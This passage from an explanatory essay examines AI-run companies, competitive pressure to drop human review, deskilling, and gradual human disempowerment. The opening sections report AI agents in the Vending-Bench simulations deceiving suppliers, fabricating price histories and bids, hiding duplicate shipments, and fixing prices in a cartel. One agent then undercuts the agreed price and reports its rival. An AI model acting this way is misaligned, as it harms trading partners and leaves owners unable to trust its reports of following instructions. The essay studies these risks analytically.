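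Some of the money came from dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models in its title deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 hid that it had received duplicate shipments and wrote this down as a policy.

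In another version, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a game from July. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 a bottle. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales stopped overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish it. Management never acted on any of the agents' reports. TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for a third model, Kimi K3.

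These agents succeeded at the wrong goal, at least if their owner also wanted to stay within the law. Price-fixing agreements between competitors are illegal in most countries, but an owner looking at the bank balance would see only that business was good. Honesty corresponds to the unmeasured quality in the worked example, and the agents moved effort away from it.

A simulation may exaggerate the problem. Andon Labs designed some of the suppliers to cheat, so an agent that deceives them is partly responding to their dishonesty, and agents may treat the simulated year as a game. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which describes how Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers, cautions that the result doesn't prove the model would do the same in a live business. Few owners would tell a manager that only the bank balance matters, so the experiment is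 better evidence of what happens when a company gives agents nothing but a financial target and nobody checks how they reach it.

It also shows that an agent's behavior in one setting may not predict its behavior in another. TechFeed notes that a few days before the reports about Opus 5, Anthropic had said that the model deceived people less often than other recent models. Both findings can be correct, because a model that is honest in most settings may still cheat when it has a strong incentive and no supervisor.

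### Telling an agent what you really want

One reply is that owners should ask for more than profit. Older software needed a number to maximize, but a language model can follow written instructions to treat suppliers fairly and can usually apply them to cases the instructions don't cover. A home-care company could tell its AI system that clients should feel looked after. AI might therefore make subtle goals easier to pursue, because the owner wouldn't have to reduce them to a number.

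There is some evidence for this. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did, and showed none of the deception Andon Labs had seen in those models. The instructions were still only to make money, so the model's restraint apparently came from its training. Good instructions could probably add more.

But Opus 4.8 also earned less. On Andon Labs' later leaderboard, the older Opus 4.7 is third, with $10,937, and Opus 4.8 isn't in the top ten. A company choosing between the two by profit alone would pick Opus 4.7, the model that cheats, even if nobody there wanted a dishonest manager or knew they had one. So a proxy such as profit can still shape the company when the agent understands subtler goals, because people use the proxy to decide which agent to keep.

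Honesty doesn't always cost money. Claude Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers but averaged only $9,235, less than its predecessor, Opus 5. Developers may be able to build models that are both honest and good at business, and a company that wanted one could test for both.

Checking that an agent followed an instruction will remain harder than giving the instruction. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the next Claude model returned to bad behavior and justified it to itself. An agent like that could read "treat suppliers fairly", decide that a misleading email was normal negotiation, and report that it had followed the instruction. The owner would have to read some of the emails to find out. An agent that aims only to report good results could do this without secretly working against its owner.

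### Teams of agents

The roadmaps describe companies with many agents, some of which check the others. In Project Vend, this checking didn't help much. The AI chief executive shared the shopkeeper's blind spots, which Anthropic puts down to both running on the same model. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful, and Anthropic thinks the clear division of roles was part of the reason. A company of agents may therefore need job descriptions as much as a human one does, which is fairly good news for the roadmaps because job descriptions are easy to write. The home-care company, for example, could give one carer the job of talking to clients, so that clients still get some attention even if nobody measures it.

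A team of agents in one company at least has a single owner. When agents work for different owners who share a resource, an agent that serves its owner well can leave less for the others, just as one farmer's pump can lower the water in a neighbour's well. Each agent's success is then a poor measure of how well the group is doing, and no owner can fix that by writing better instructions for their own agent.

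### Medvi and the people who correct companies

Companies pursued proxies long before AI, and people often corrected them. Customers left, courts awarded damages, and employees refused to take part or told a journalist. The same could happen to AI-run companies. But Medvi, the telehealth company that in 2026 seemed to nearly fulfill Altman's prediction of a one-person billion-dollar company, has almost no employees who could refuse.

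Medvi sells weight-loss drugs online. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* says that the *New York Times* called it a "$1.8 billion company" with two employees, and that its founder, Matthew Gallagher, then said he had been building the fastest-growing company in history. The headline doesn't make clear whether $1.8 billion is the company's sales or its value, which can differ widely when a company passes much of its revenue on to suppliers.

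Medvi depended on suppliers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected to labels that named Medvi as the maker of drugs it didn't make. With two employees, it must also have relied on outsiders to prescribe and deliver the drugs. So its small headcount reflects outsourcing as well as AI, and is weak evidence of how much medical work AI can do.

AI played a clearer part in the marketing. According to reports that Forrester cites, Medvi apparently used AI to fabricate videos and create social media profiles for doctors who didn't exist. Journalists had reported in 2025 that patients in its before-and-after pictures weren't real either. Separately, in its warning letter, the FDA objected to the labels, to claims that Medvi's drugs were equivalent to brand-name ones, which FDA tests haven't established, and to how the company distributed drugs across state lines. These are allegations,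 and Forrester sells advice about AI, so it has an interest in doubting stories in which a founder needs hardly any help.

The Medvi case supports a narrower part of Christiano's argument, that AI makes it much cheaper to improve a measure than to improve what it stands for. An AI image of a slimmer patient costs almost nothing and may raise sales at once, while helping a real patient lose weight takes months and requires a drug that works. The case isn't an example of an AI system choosing a bad target, because a person set Medvi's goals and was responsible for its advertising. Sellers of weight-loss products were also inventing happy customers long before computers could generate pictures of them.

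The usual corrections worked to some extent, since journalists exposed the pictures and the FDA threatened further action. But they were slow, and articles celebrating the company still appeared in 2026, after journalists had reported the fake patients. Regulators and journalists might shorten the delay by using AI too, for instance to search thousands of advertisements for generated faces.

Employees' role in correcting a company is harder to replace. At Anthropic's shop, people stopped the onion contract and the illegal wage because they happened to be talking to the agent. An advertising campaign with fake doctors would once have needed actors, a photographer and several office staff, any of whom could have objected or later told a regulator. When AI does their work, the company loses the people most likely to notice that something is wrong.

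## Whether companies can stop at a stage or go back

A company that worries about losing the people who notice its mistakes could keep some of them or rehire them later. Whether it can do so and stay competitive depends on its rivals, and a vendor and the risk researchers make nearly the same claim about that pressure. Masad says that self-driving companies will force an "existential choice" on their competitors, who must change how they work or watch others do what they can't. Kulveit and colleagues say that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually be displaced by those who don't.

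Microsoft seems to disagree, since its 2026 post lets leaders decide how much to involve people in each piece of work. An insurer could then let agents process changes of address and permanently keep people on disputed claims. But the same post says that companies that reorganise now will get "harder to catch with every cycle". If that happens, an insurer can keep its people on disputed claims only as long as it doesn't lose too many customers by doing so.

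### A game with two companies

Suppose two insurers of the same size, A and B, have people review the claims that their AI agents settle, and each earns $10 million a year. If only A drops the review, it settles claims faster and wins customers from B, so A earns $13 million and B earns $6 million. If both drop it, neither wins customers from the other and both pay for mistakes that reviewers used to catch, so each earns $8 million.

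| What A does | What B does | A earns | A earns if dropping review costs 4 in liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps review | Keeps review | 10 | 10 |
| Drops review | Keeps review | 13 | 9 |
| Keeps review | Drops review | 6 | 6 |
| Drops review | Drops review | 8 | 4 |

Without liability, A earns more by dropping review whatever B does. It earns 13 instead of 10 if B keeps review, and 8 instead of 6 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop review and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even a manager who foresees this outcome does better by dropping review, so it can happen without anyone being reckless or badly informed.

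Now suppose the law makes insurers pay for harm from decisions that nobody reviewed, which costs a company that drops review 4 on average. Each company now does better by keeping review whatever its rival does, so both keep it and earn 10. The cost has to be more than 3 for this to happen. At 2.5, A would still drop review if B kept it, but not if B had already dropped it, so one insurer would probably review claims while the other didn't. Below 2, both would drop review anyway and earn less than they would without the law.

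If regulators catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to be 40 to average 4 per offender. Regulators would also have to check that the review is real, because an insurer could keep a few employees who approve everything.

These results depend on the numbers chosen, which are based on the assumption that review slows a company down and that customers leave because of it. If customers could see which insurer was careful and preferred it, A might earn only 9 by dropping review while B kept it, and the dilemma would disappear. The results also depend on the assumption that careless decisions hurt the insurers themselves. If most of the harm fell on customers with wrongly refused claims, both companies might earn 12 without review and have no reason to bring it back. The risk scenarios are mostly about harm to people outside the company, and an agreement between rivals wouldn't help with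 that kind of harm even if they kept to it.

The insurers in the game also decide only once, while real insurers can decide again each year. A might gain 3 in the first year by dropping review, but if B then dropped it too, A would earn 2 less in every later year than if both had kept it. Two patient companies could therefore both hold back if each could see what the other was doing. This is harder with 20 companies, because one newcomer can upset the arrangement. Critch also mentions antitrust law as an obstacle, since rivals that agree to slow down together may be breaking it.

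### The same trap with many companies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, prove a similar result for any number of competing companies, but their model is about replacing workers rather than dropping review. A company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but its rivals bear most of the cost, because people who lose their wages buy less from every company in the industry.

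Suppose replacing one worker saves a company 5 and costs the industry 8 in sales. If ten equal companies share the lost sales, the company that replaced the worker loses only 0.8 and comes out 4.2 ahead, while the other nine lose 7.2 between them. A company with no rivals would keep the worker, because replacing them would cost it the full 8. In the model, more competition leads to more excess automation. With one set of illustrative figures, companies in a very competitive market automate twice as much as would be best for them as a group.

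Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that voluntary agreements don't hold, because each company does better by breaking them. They propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes other companies, which would be 7.2 in the example. The tax has the same effect as the liability cost for the insurers.

The proof shows that companies can fall into the trap even when every manager foresees it, but not that any real industry is in one. The companies in the model are identical and choose once, at the same time. In the basic version, wages never change and owners spend nothing on the industry's products, although the result still holds when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions.

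### Whether the pressure is real yet

Gartner (2026) found that companies with high returns from agents or other automation had cut staff at nearly the same rate as companies with small or negative returns. It surveyed 350 executives in the third quarter of 2025, all at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion that were testing or using the technology. About 80% reported cutting staff. If automating before others do paid as well as it does in the game, companies that had replaced people should be doing better than those that hadn't.

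This is only a moderately strong reason to doubt that large companies can already gain much by replacing people, because the executives judged their own returns and some cuts may not have had time to pay off. The survey also took place before agents improved around the end of 2025. In addition, a company can cut staff without dropping review. An insurer, for example, could dismiss its typists and keep every reviewer. Gartner, which sells such advice, concludes that companies should invest in people who guide the machines.

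One reason so many companies cut staff without a clear reward may be that executives act on what they expect their rivals to do. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return in an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives. Yet 64% of the executives said the risk of falling behind makes them invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Similarly, Microsoft found that 65% of workers who use AI fear falling behind if they don't adapt quickly.

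Fear of losing customers can push companies from one stage to the next as effectively as actually losing them, at least for a while. But the fear should fade if cautious companies visibly do well, whereas a company that is actually losing customers has to respond right away. Fear alone is therefore unlikely to keep Critch's production web going.

Gartner also predicts that autonomous business will create more jobs than it removes by 2028 or 2029. One reason it gives is that customers want to deal with people when the stakes are high and they need to trust someone. Where that is true, customers will pay for human involvement, and a company can keep it without a law requiring it. Customer demand is much less likely to keep people involved in work that customers never see, such as checking a supplier's safety records.

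### How slowly companies adopt new technology

A cautious company may also have more time than the vendors suggest. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* discusses the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who expect AI's large economic effects to take decades. They argue that inventing AI methods, building products and adopting them each happen at a different pace. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, since testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. An AI model might pass an insurance exam years before an insurer has connected it to old records, rewritten its procedures and satisfied a regulator.

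Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence, adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and that many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical tools. AI has become far more capable since they made this argument, but their claim is mainly about adoption. The Census Bureau found that most American businesses still used no AI in August 2026, which is compatible with their claim.

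An average adoption speed can hide large differences between industries. Replit changed within months, and a software company that competes with it gets no extra time because hospitals adopt AI slowly. Slow adoption may also just postpone the choice. A careful insurer might have 15 years to decide instead of two, but if its rivals' agents eventually settle claims faster and better, it will face the same pressure then.

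Slowness that comes from rules is different, because if the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription, no hospital can win patients from another by skipping the signature. While the rule lasts, it works like the liability cost in the game.

### How much caution costs

The size of the disadvantage matters a great deal, because a company can survive a small one for a long time. In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano argued that keeping human values would reduce efficiency so little that careless competitors would gain ground very slowly. He imagined someone who saves 95% of their income while everyone else saves 99% on average. He said this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, though it would fall by only about a third if wealth simply grows in proportion to the savings rate. Either way, the person would be thousands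 of times richer than at the start.

This is a good argument about investors but a weaker one about companies. An investor who earns slightly less than others still has the money, whereas a company that charges slightly more than its rivals can lose most of its customers within a few years. An airline with fares 4% above everyone else's could be in serious trouble.

Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run, but he worried about the early period. In his example, two countries both want to preserve human values, but one gradually develops a business culture focused only on efficiency. That country pulls ahead, and the other lets a similar culture grow so that it can keep up. The changes add up over the years, although each one is too small to make regulators in either country act.

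Christiano asked why people who care only about power would gain it faster than people who invest just as much for another goal. Critch answered that the second group would often find it easiest to copy the first, or to invest in it. Christiano agreed that the first group would have an advantage once others were copying it, but he still didn't see why it would have been ahead to begin with.

The cost of checking AI might explain the early lead. When agents first become good at a job, a company may have no cheap way to supervise them, so careful companies pay a lot for people to read the agents' decisions. Better tools could later cut that cost to almost nothing. Caution would then be expensive only in the first years, which is compatible with what both men said about the long run.

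Carl Shulman added that a few large countries lead the world economy. He thought they were few enough to reach an agreement, and powerful enough to stay ahead of everyone else even if they gave up a good deal of efficiency. Most companies can give up much less efficiency before falling behind, so they would probably need governments to act first.

### Why going back is harder than stopping

A company stops at a stage by handing no more work to AI agents. To go back, it has to give people work that agents have taken over, and the people who used to do that work may have left or forgotten how.

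A law that would have stopped the two insurers from dropping review might fail to bring it back once they have dropped it. Suppose both have already done so when the liability cost of 4 comes in, and that hiring and training new reviewers costs each company 3 in the first year. If B does nothing, A earns 4 by doing nothing too. If A restores review, it earns 6 minus the 3 for rebuilding, which leaves 3 in the first year. Restoring review pays for itself after a year and a half, but a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit would leave things as they are. If B restores review, A gains only 1 a year by doing the same and needs three years to recover the cost.

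The cost of 3 is also a guess. The cost might be close to zero for work that people can learn in a week, and far higher than 3 for work that takes ten years to master.

### A company that brought people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows how easily a company can partly go back. In 2024 it said its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents, and that December it said it had hired nobody for a year. Ivanova reports that in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and had ended up with "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

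Klarna's return to human customer service was small at first. The company had two new freelance agents and was testing a scheme that let people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. It still didn't replace other employees who left, and a spokesperson described it as "very much still AI-first". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped the new recruits would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna used through outside contractors.

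Klarna never stopped using people for customer service. A software engineer who tested its chatbot in 2024 found that it quoted the company's documents and quickly passed him on to a person. Klarna could bring more people back because many people still did this work and a new hire can learn it fairly fast. Customers could also tell when the service got worse.

Klarna's case is good evidence that a company can go back when AI does a job badly. McDonald's did much the same when it ended a three-year trial of AI at its drive-throughs, where the system had tried to add bacon to an ice cream order. Neither case is much evidence for or against Critch's claim, which is about work that AI does faster and better than people. A company that went back in that situation would work more slowly and at greater expense while its rivals kept using AI.

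### Whether people lose their skills

Some of the best evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel and an AI system can point out possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, whether a doctor used the AI depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

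The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations beforehand and 22.4% afterward, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average. A fall of this size within a few months would be alarming if the AI caused it.

There are good reasons to doubt this result. The patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and the study didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. Venet Osmani, an expert on clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so a heavier workload may explain the result.

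A Norwegian trial came closer to testing whether people can go back. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Neither the experienced nor the less experienced doctors had measurably lost skill by the end. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell back to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, that final rate was not significantly different from the group's starting rate.

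The Norwegian trial has the better design, because the researchers planned the comparison in advance and tested the same doctors in all three phases. But it included only six doctors, all experienced, and the AI hadn't helped them find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses and concludes that the evidence that relying on AI does harm comes from single studies or weak designs. From this evidence, we can't yet tell how large the loss of skill is or how long it lasts.

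The doctors in both studies also kept performing every examination themselves, with or without the AI's hints, whereas a supervisor of claims agents might go five years without settling a claim herself. She would probably lose more skill than these doctors did, but neither study tested a situation like hers.

### Staff, training and dependence on other companies

A company can lose skills even if no individual does. One cause is reduced training. Kulveit and colleagues expect training to fall once companies foresee automation, and they call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Suppose it takes eight years to train an underwriter, the person who decides which risks an insurer accepts. An insurer that stops hiring trainees in 2027 won't have a shortage at first, because its experienced underwriters are still there. If it resumes hiring them in 2037, when many of those underwriters have retired,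 its own trainees won't be ready until 2045.

The insurer could instead hire underwriters from a rival, but only if some rival has kept training them. Each company saves money by leaving the training to others, as in the two-company game. One company can therefore go back fairly easily while most others still employ people, but if they all automate within the same few years, there may be no trained people left to hire.

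Companies that deal with one another can also make it hard for each other to go back. If a supermarket returns to human buyers while its suppliers still negotiate through AI agents that agree on prices in seconds, the best deals may be gone before its buyers have read the offers. The supermarket would need its suppliers to slow down too. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, calls this kind of problem lock-in. He explains in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that it often has less to do with which technology is better than with coordination, money already spent and habit.

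One of his examples is railway track width. The United States had more than 20 incompatible widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory sped up the move to a single standard. Once neighbouring lines had the same width, a railway that changed back would have cut itself off from their trains. A company surrounded by automated suppliers, customers and banks could be in a similar position, even if it had kept all its skilled staff.

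A company can prepare to go back to an earlier stage before it needs to. An insurer, for example, might have its staff settle claims without AI one day a month and keep hiring a few trainees each year. Both precautions cost money that a rival could save, so competition would discourage them too, but they are still much cheaper than keeping people on every claim.

### Conflict and resistance

The discussion so far treats companies as the only ones who decide whether to stop or go back. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios make this mistake about society as a whole. He says the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the AI researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes things worse. For example, companies grow rich from AI, use the money to influence politics, and grow richer still. He thinks the scenarios leave out feedback in the other direction, in which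 people see what is happening, organize and slow it down.

Jedlička's historical examples include the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing than earlier generations.

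Resistance can change the two-company game. If a union wins the same rule on human review from every insurer, no insurer loses customers to another by following it. Strikes and boycotts against companies that drop review would also reduce those companies' earnings. Resistance that affects only one company may do little, because its work can move to a rival.

Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, which Kulveit and colleagues expect, because he expects countries to handle AI differently. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government controls both its economy and public debate more tightly. A stronger version of his point is that a large market can apply its rules to every company that sells there, including foreign ones. Its own companies would then be protected from careless rivals at home,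 though not in other countries.

The paper by Kulveit and colleagues predates this critique but answers parts of it. They expect regulation to serve mostly as a stopgap, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. Countries that limit AI may also fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in places where people have the least influence. Citizens who turn to the state for protection come to depend on it, and a government that pays most people's income has more power over them than one that relies on their taxes.

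They also argue that protest may stop working. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order, and AI could replace many of them. A state with good enough AI might also predict and prevent unrest. Jedlička objects that they simply assume this. The argument is plausible for a late stage, but the first large waves of job losses would probably come while most soldiers and police officers are still human. For that stage, the scenario needs an explanation of why protest fails.

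Jedlička acknowledges several of his critique's limits. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Governments may crush a revolt and end up stronger, and employees whose jobs depend on AI companies may side with them. Conflict can also speed up automation. He thinks *AI 2027* may be closer to reality because it includes an arms race between the United States and China, but in that scenario the race is a main reason officials keep using a dangerous system. He shows that more outcomes are possible than the gradual scenarios describe, but doesn't estimate how likely each one is.

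He also accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out. After 20 years, a successful revolt could force companies to switch their agents off, but the companies might no longer have enough trained people to take over the work.

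## From one AI-run company to a whole economy of them

A handover roadmap describes changes to one company and leaves everything around it as it was. The company's customers still earn wages, its bank still employs people who question unusual payments, and judges and voters can still act against it. Risk scenarios describe what happens once the customers, banks and courts have automated too.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, said that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The layoff trap applies to Block too, since it earns money when people shop. A cut that would be profitable if Block acted alone could leave it worse off if every company did the same.

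When machines took over most farm work in rich countries, shops didn't run out of customers, because people found other jobs. Anyone who thinks an automated economy would fail people has to explain what would be different this time. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines each did a narrow job, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder work. AI may be able to do the harder work too, so new industries could hire hardly anyone.

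### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues cite two figures for the US economy. Roughly 60% of it goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending comes to about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. The figures add up to more than 100% because they measure different things. A nurse's salary counts towards the 60%, and the shoes she buys with it count towards the 70%. People therefore appear to do most of the economy's work and choose most of what it makes.

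People sometimes influence the economy on purpose, such as by striking or boycotting a company. They also influence it without trying, because a company that needs workers and customers has to offer them something. A mine owner who cares nothing for his miners still needs them fit enough to dig. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen an economy without it. If AI did the digging, the owner would no longer have that reason to keep miners healthy.

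Being needed has never guaranteed good treatment. Slave owners needed their slaves, who had no bargaining power because they couldn't leave. But rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, whose labour almost nobody needs, partly because pensioners can vote and most people want their parents looked after. The argument therefore best supports the claim that people would lose one important protection if their labour were no longer needed. It leaves open how well the other protections would work on their own.

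Kulveit and colleagues say much the same about governments, which need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools, and they think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations later. They cite "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, as evidence for the opposite case. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and can use the oil or other income to keep the elite and the army loyal, and their citizens take less part in politics.

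One reader of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues wanted more evidence of this kind and more concrete scenarios. Rentier states are a reasonable comparison, but they don't all turn out alike. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it still is one. Today's democracies would also have working courts and elections before AI profits replaced wages as their main source of tax.

The argument about culture concerns which ideas survive. A sect that forbade its members to farm would starve, and its teaching would probably die with it. If AI systems write and pass on most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading no matter how badly its human followers did.

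Institutions can correct one another, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they can also influence one another for the worse. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Attempts to fix a problem can also create new weaknesses. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read.

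The tobacco example also supports the other side, because governments did eventually tax and restrict cigarettes. Doctors, lawyers and journalists who weren't paid by the tobacco companies did much of the work that led to this. An automated economy would need people who are similarly independent and know enough to raise valid objections.

### When software buys from software

Gartner's roadmap extends beyond the single company to machine customers, which Gartner says are "gaining economic agency". A printer that orders ink from a supplier's software still buys what its owner wants.

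A household's agent may express its owner's wishes less accurately. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics paper on AI agents in markets, points out that people who use such agents weigh the quality of the agent's decisions against the effort it saves them, and that companies design the agents and make money from them. An agent might choose a washing machine partly because the manufacturer pays the agent's developer a commission. The household gets a decent machine and saves an afternoon, but if a million households use the same agent, the commission affects which machines factories make.

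Official statistics would count all of these purchases as consumer spending, so the 70% could stay the same for years while people's preferences had less and less effect on what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also tracking measures such as how much AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of large companies' major decisions they make. These would be harder to collect but would come closer to measuring whose preferences affect production.

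Machine customers could also weaken one of Gartner's reasons for optimism about jobs. Gartner predicts that AI will play a part in 40% of services by 2028, and that some customers may pay extra to be served by a person. A hotel guest might well pay more for a human receptionist, but an AI agent that books hotels for a company has no reason to unless somebody has told it to.

### What happens to the shareholders' money

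Purchases between companies are harmless if the profits end up with people who can spend them as they like. Christiano pressed Critch on this point, arguing that if every automated company in the production web obeys its shareholders, the companies will still trade with each other and produce just as efficiently. But the proceeds will belong to the shareholders, who want food and clean water more than another factory. Christiano asked where an obedient company would start using its resources in ways its shareholders didn't want. He argued that competition explains why companies produce so much, but not what their owners do with the results.

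Part of Critch's reply was that companies would fail to negotiate the slower pace that all their boards would prefer. They would find it easier to agree on simple aims, such as producing more, than on complicated ones, such as protecting what people value.

He also argued that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls compound. If an AI system preserves 99% of what its owners want at each of 100 steps, and every loss carries over to the next step, only 37% is left at the end.

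The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way. If the owners correct them after every ten steps, the figure never falls below 90%, and an obedient company would let them do so. Christiano said that a system that satisfies its owner day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a central example of misalignment. His argument is stronger here, because Critch's ending requires companies to stop benefiting their owners, and truly obedient companies wouldn't.

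Critch's reply that bargaining fails explains damage to things nobody owns much better than it explains a missing dividend. A chemical company's shareholder might receive a good dividend and still drink polluted water, because the company keeps the savings from polluting while everyone in the area shares the harm. Each company could serve its shareholders' financial interests while together they ruin a river.

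Obedience also does little for people other than the owner. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes an AI assistant that keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms for a manager, so her colleagues can't arrange their own work. The paper measures how much influence a bystander's actions still have on what happens next. The amount of influence bystanders lost varied greatly with the assistant's goal, and more capable assistants didn't always cause a greater loss. Developers could therefore reduce this harm if the person paying for the assistant wanted them to.

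In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct this century through two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology. He put the chance of a single takeover of the world at about 3% at most. Carl Shulman thought that AI systems that really tried to help their users and didn't lie to them would remove most of the danger, because they would tell people what was coming.

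### Advisers who would warn people

The researcher Tom Davidson develops Shulman's idea furthest, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that a few dozen people lead the most powerful states and AI companies. If AI does what these leaders ask, they will have truthful advisers far more capable than any person, which will warn them if they are about to lose control. The leaders will want to keep control, and there are few enough of them to negotiate. Because they deal with one another repeatedly, they can also punish anyone who breaks an agreement.

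Davidson adds that owners can compete without giving up what they own. An investor could let her AI system make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still decide how to spend the profits. He guesses that scenarios where everybody loses power even though AI is obedient are a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This argument is strong for the people at the top but much weaker for everyone else, because a president's adviser would explain how the president can keep power, which may not help the voters. Davidson accepts this, and expects that gradual disempowerment with obedient AI would mostly leave a few people in charge.

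Ordinary people could have AI advisers too. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay on AI and democracy, imagines every citizen having an AI delegate that follows council meetings, claims benefits and tracks what elected representatives do. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, hopes that personal agents will make it much easier for people to reach agreements, as does Krier in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*.

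Cheaper bargaining could help, for example, when a factory's smoke costs each of 5,000 households $10 a year. A filter would cost $20,000 a year and save the households $50,000. If bargaining takes $20 worth of each household's time, nobody will bother. If agents can do it for $1 per household, each household pays $5 ($4 for the filter and $1 for the bargaining) and is $5 better off.

But each household would do better still if the others paid for the filter. Easy negotiation doesn't remove that temptation, which also makes voluntary agreements fail in the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Advisers could reveal the problem and draft an agreement, but somebody would still have to enforce it.

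Today's AI agents would be poor delegates. *Building Political Superintelligence* describes an experiment in which AI agents with different goals had to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done. In another experiment, an AI system's advice on shareholder votes matched that of professional advisers quite well, but small changes to a proposal's wording easily reversed the advice. Better models may overcome both problems, but they won't settle who controls the delegate, which may run on a model owned by the company its user wants to complain about.

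People may also choose not to hear the warnings. Davidson describes a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies, in which most customers come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some people still pay for truthful advice, but they are warier of AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson wrote the scenario as the strongest case for a view he mostly rejects. It is more believable than one in which nobody is warned, but it requires people to ignore good advice for a long time while their own position gets worse.

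### A model in which AI can do all work

Whether people keep their influence depends partly on how they get their income. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy where computing power keeps growing and AI can do any job given enough of it. This includes physical jobs, because he assumes AI can control the necessary machines.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which doesn't have to increase for the economy to keep growing. He suggests that bottleneck work might include producing energy and feeding people. An economy can't grow for long if any bottleneck stays the same size, so AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work. People can go on working, but nobody will pay them more than it would cost to have AI do the same job.

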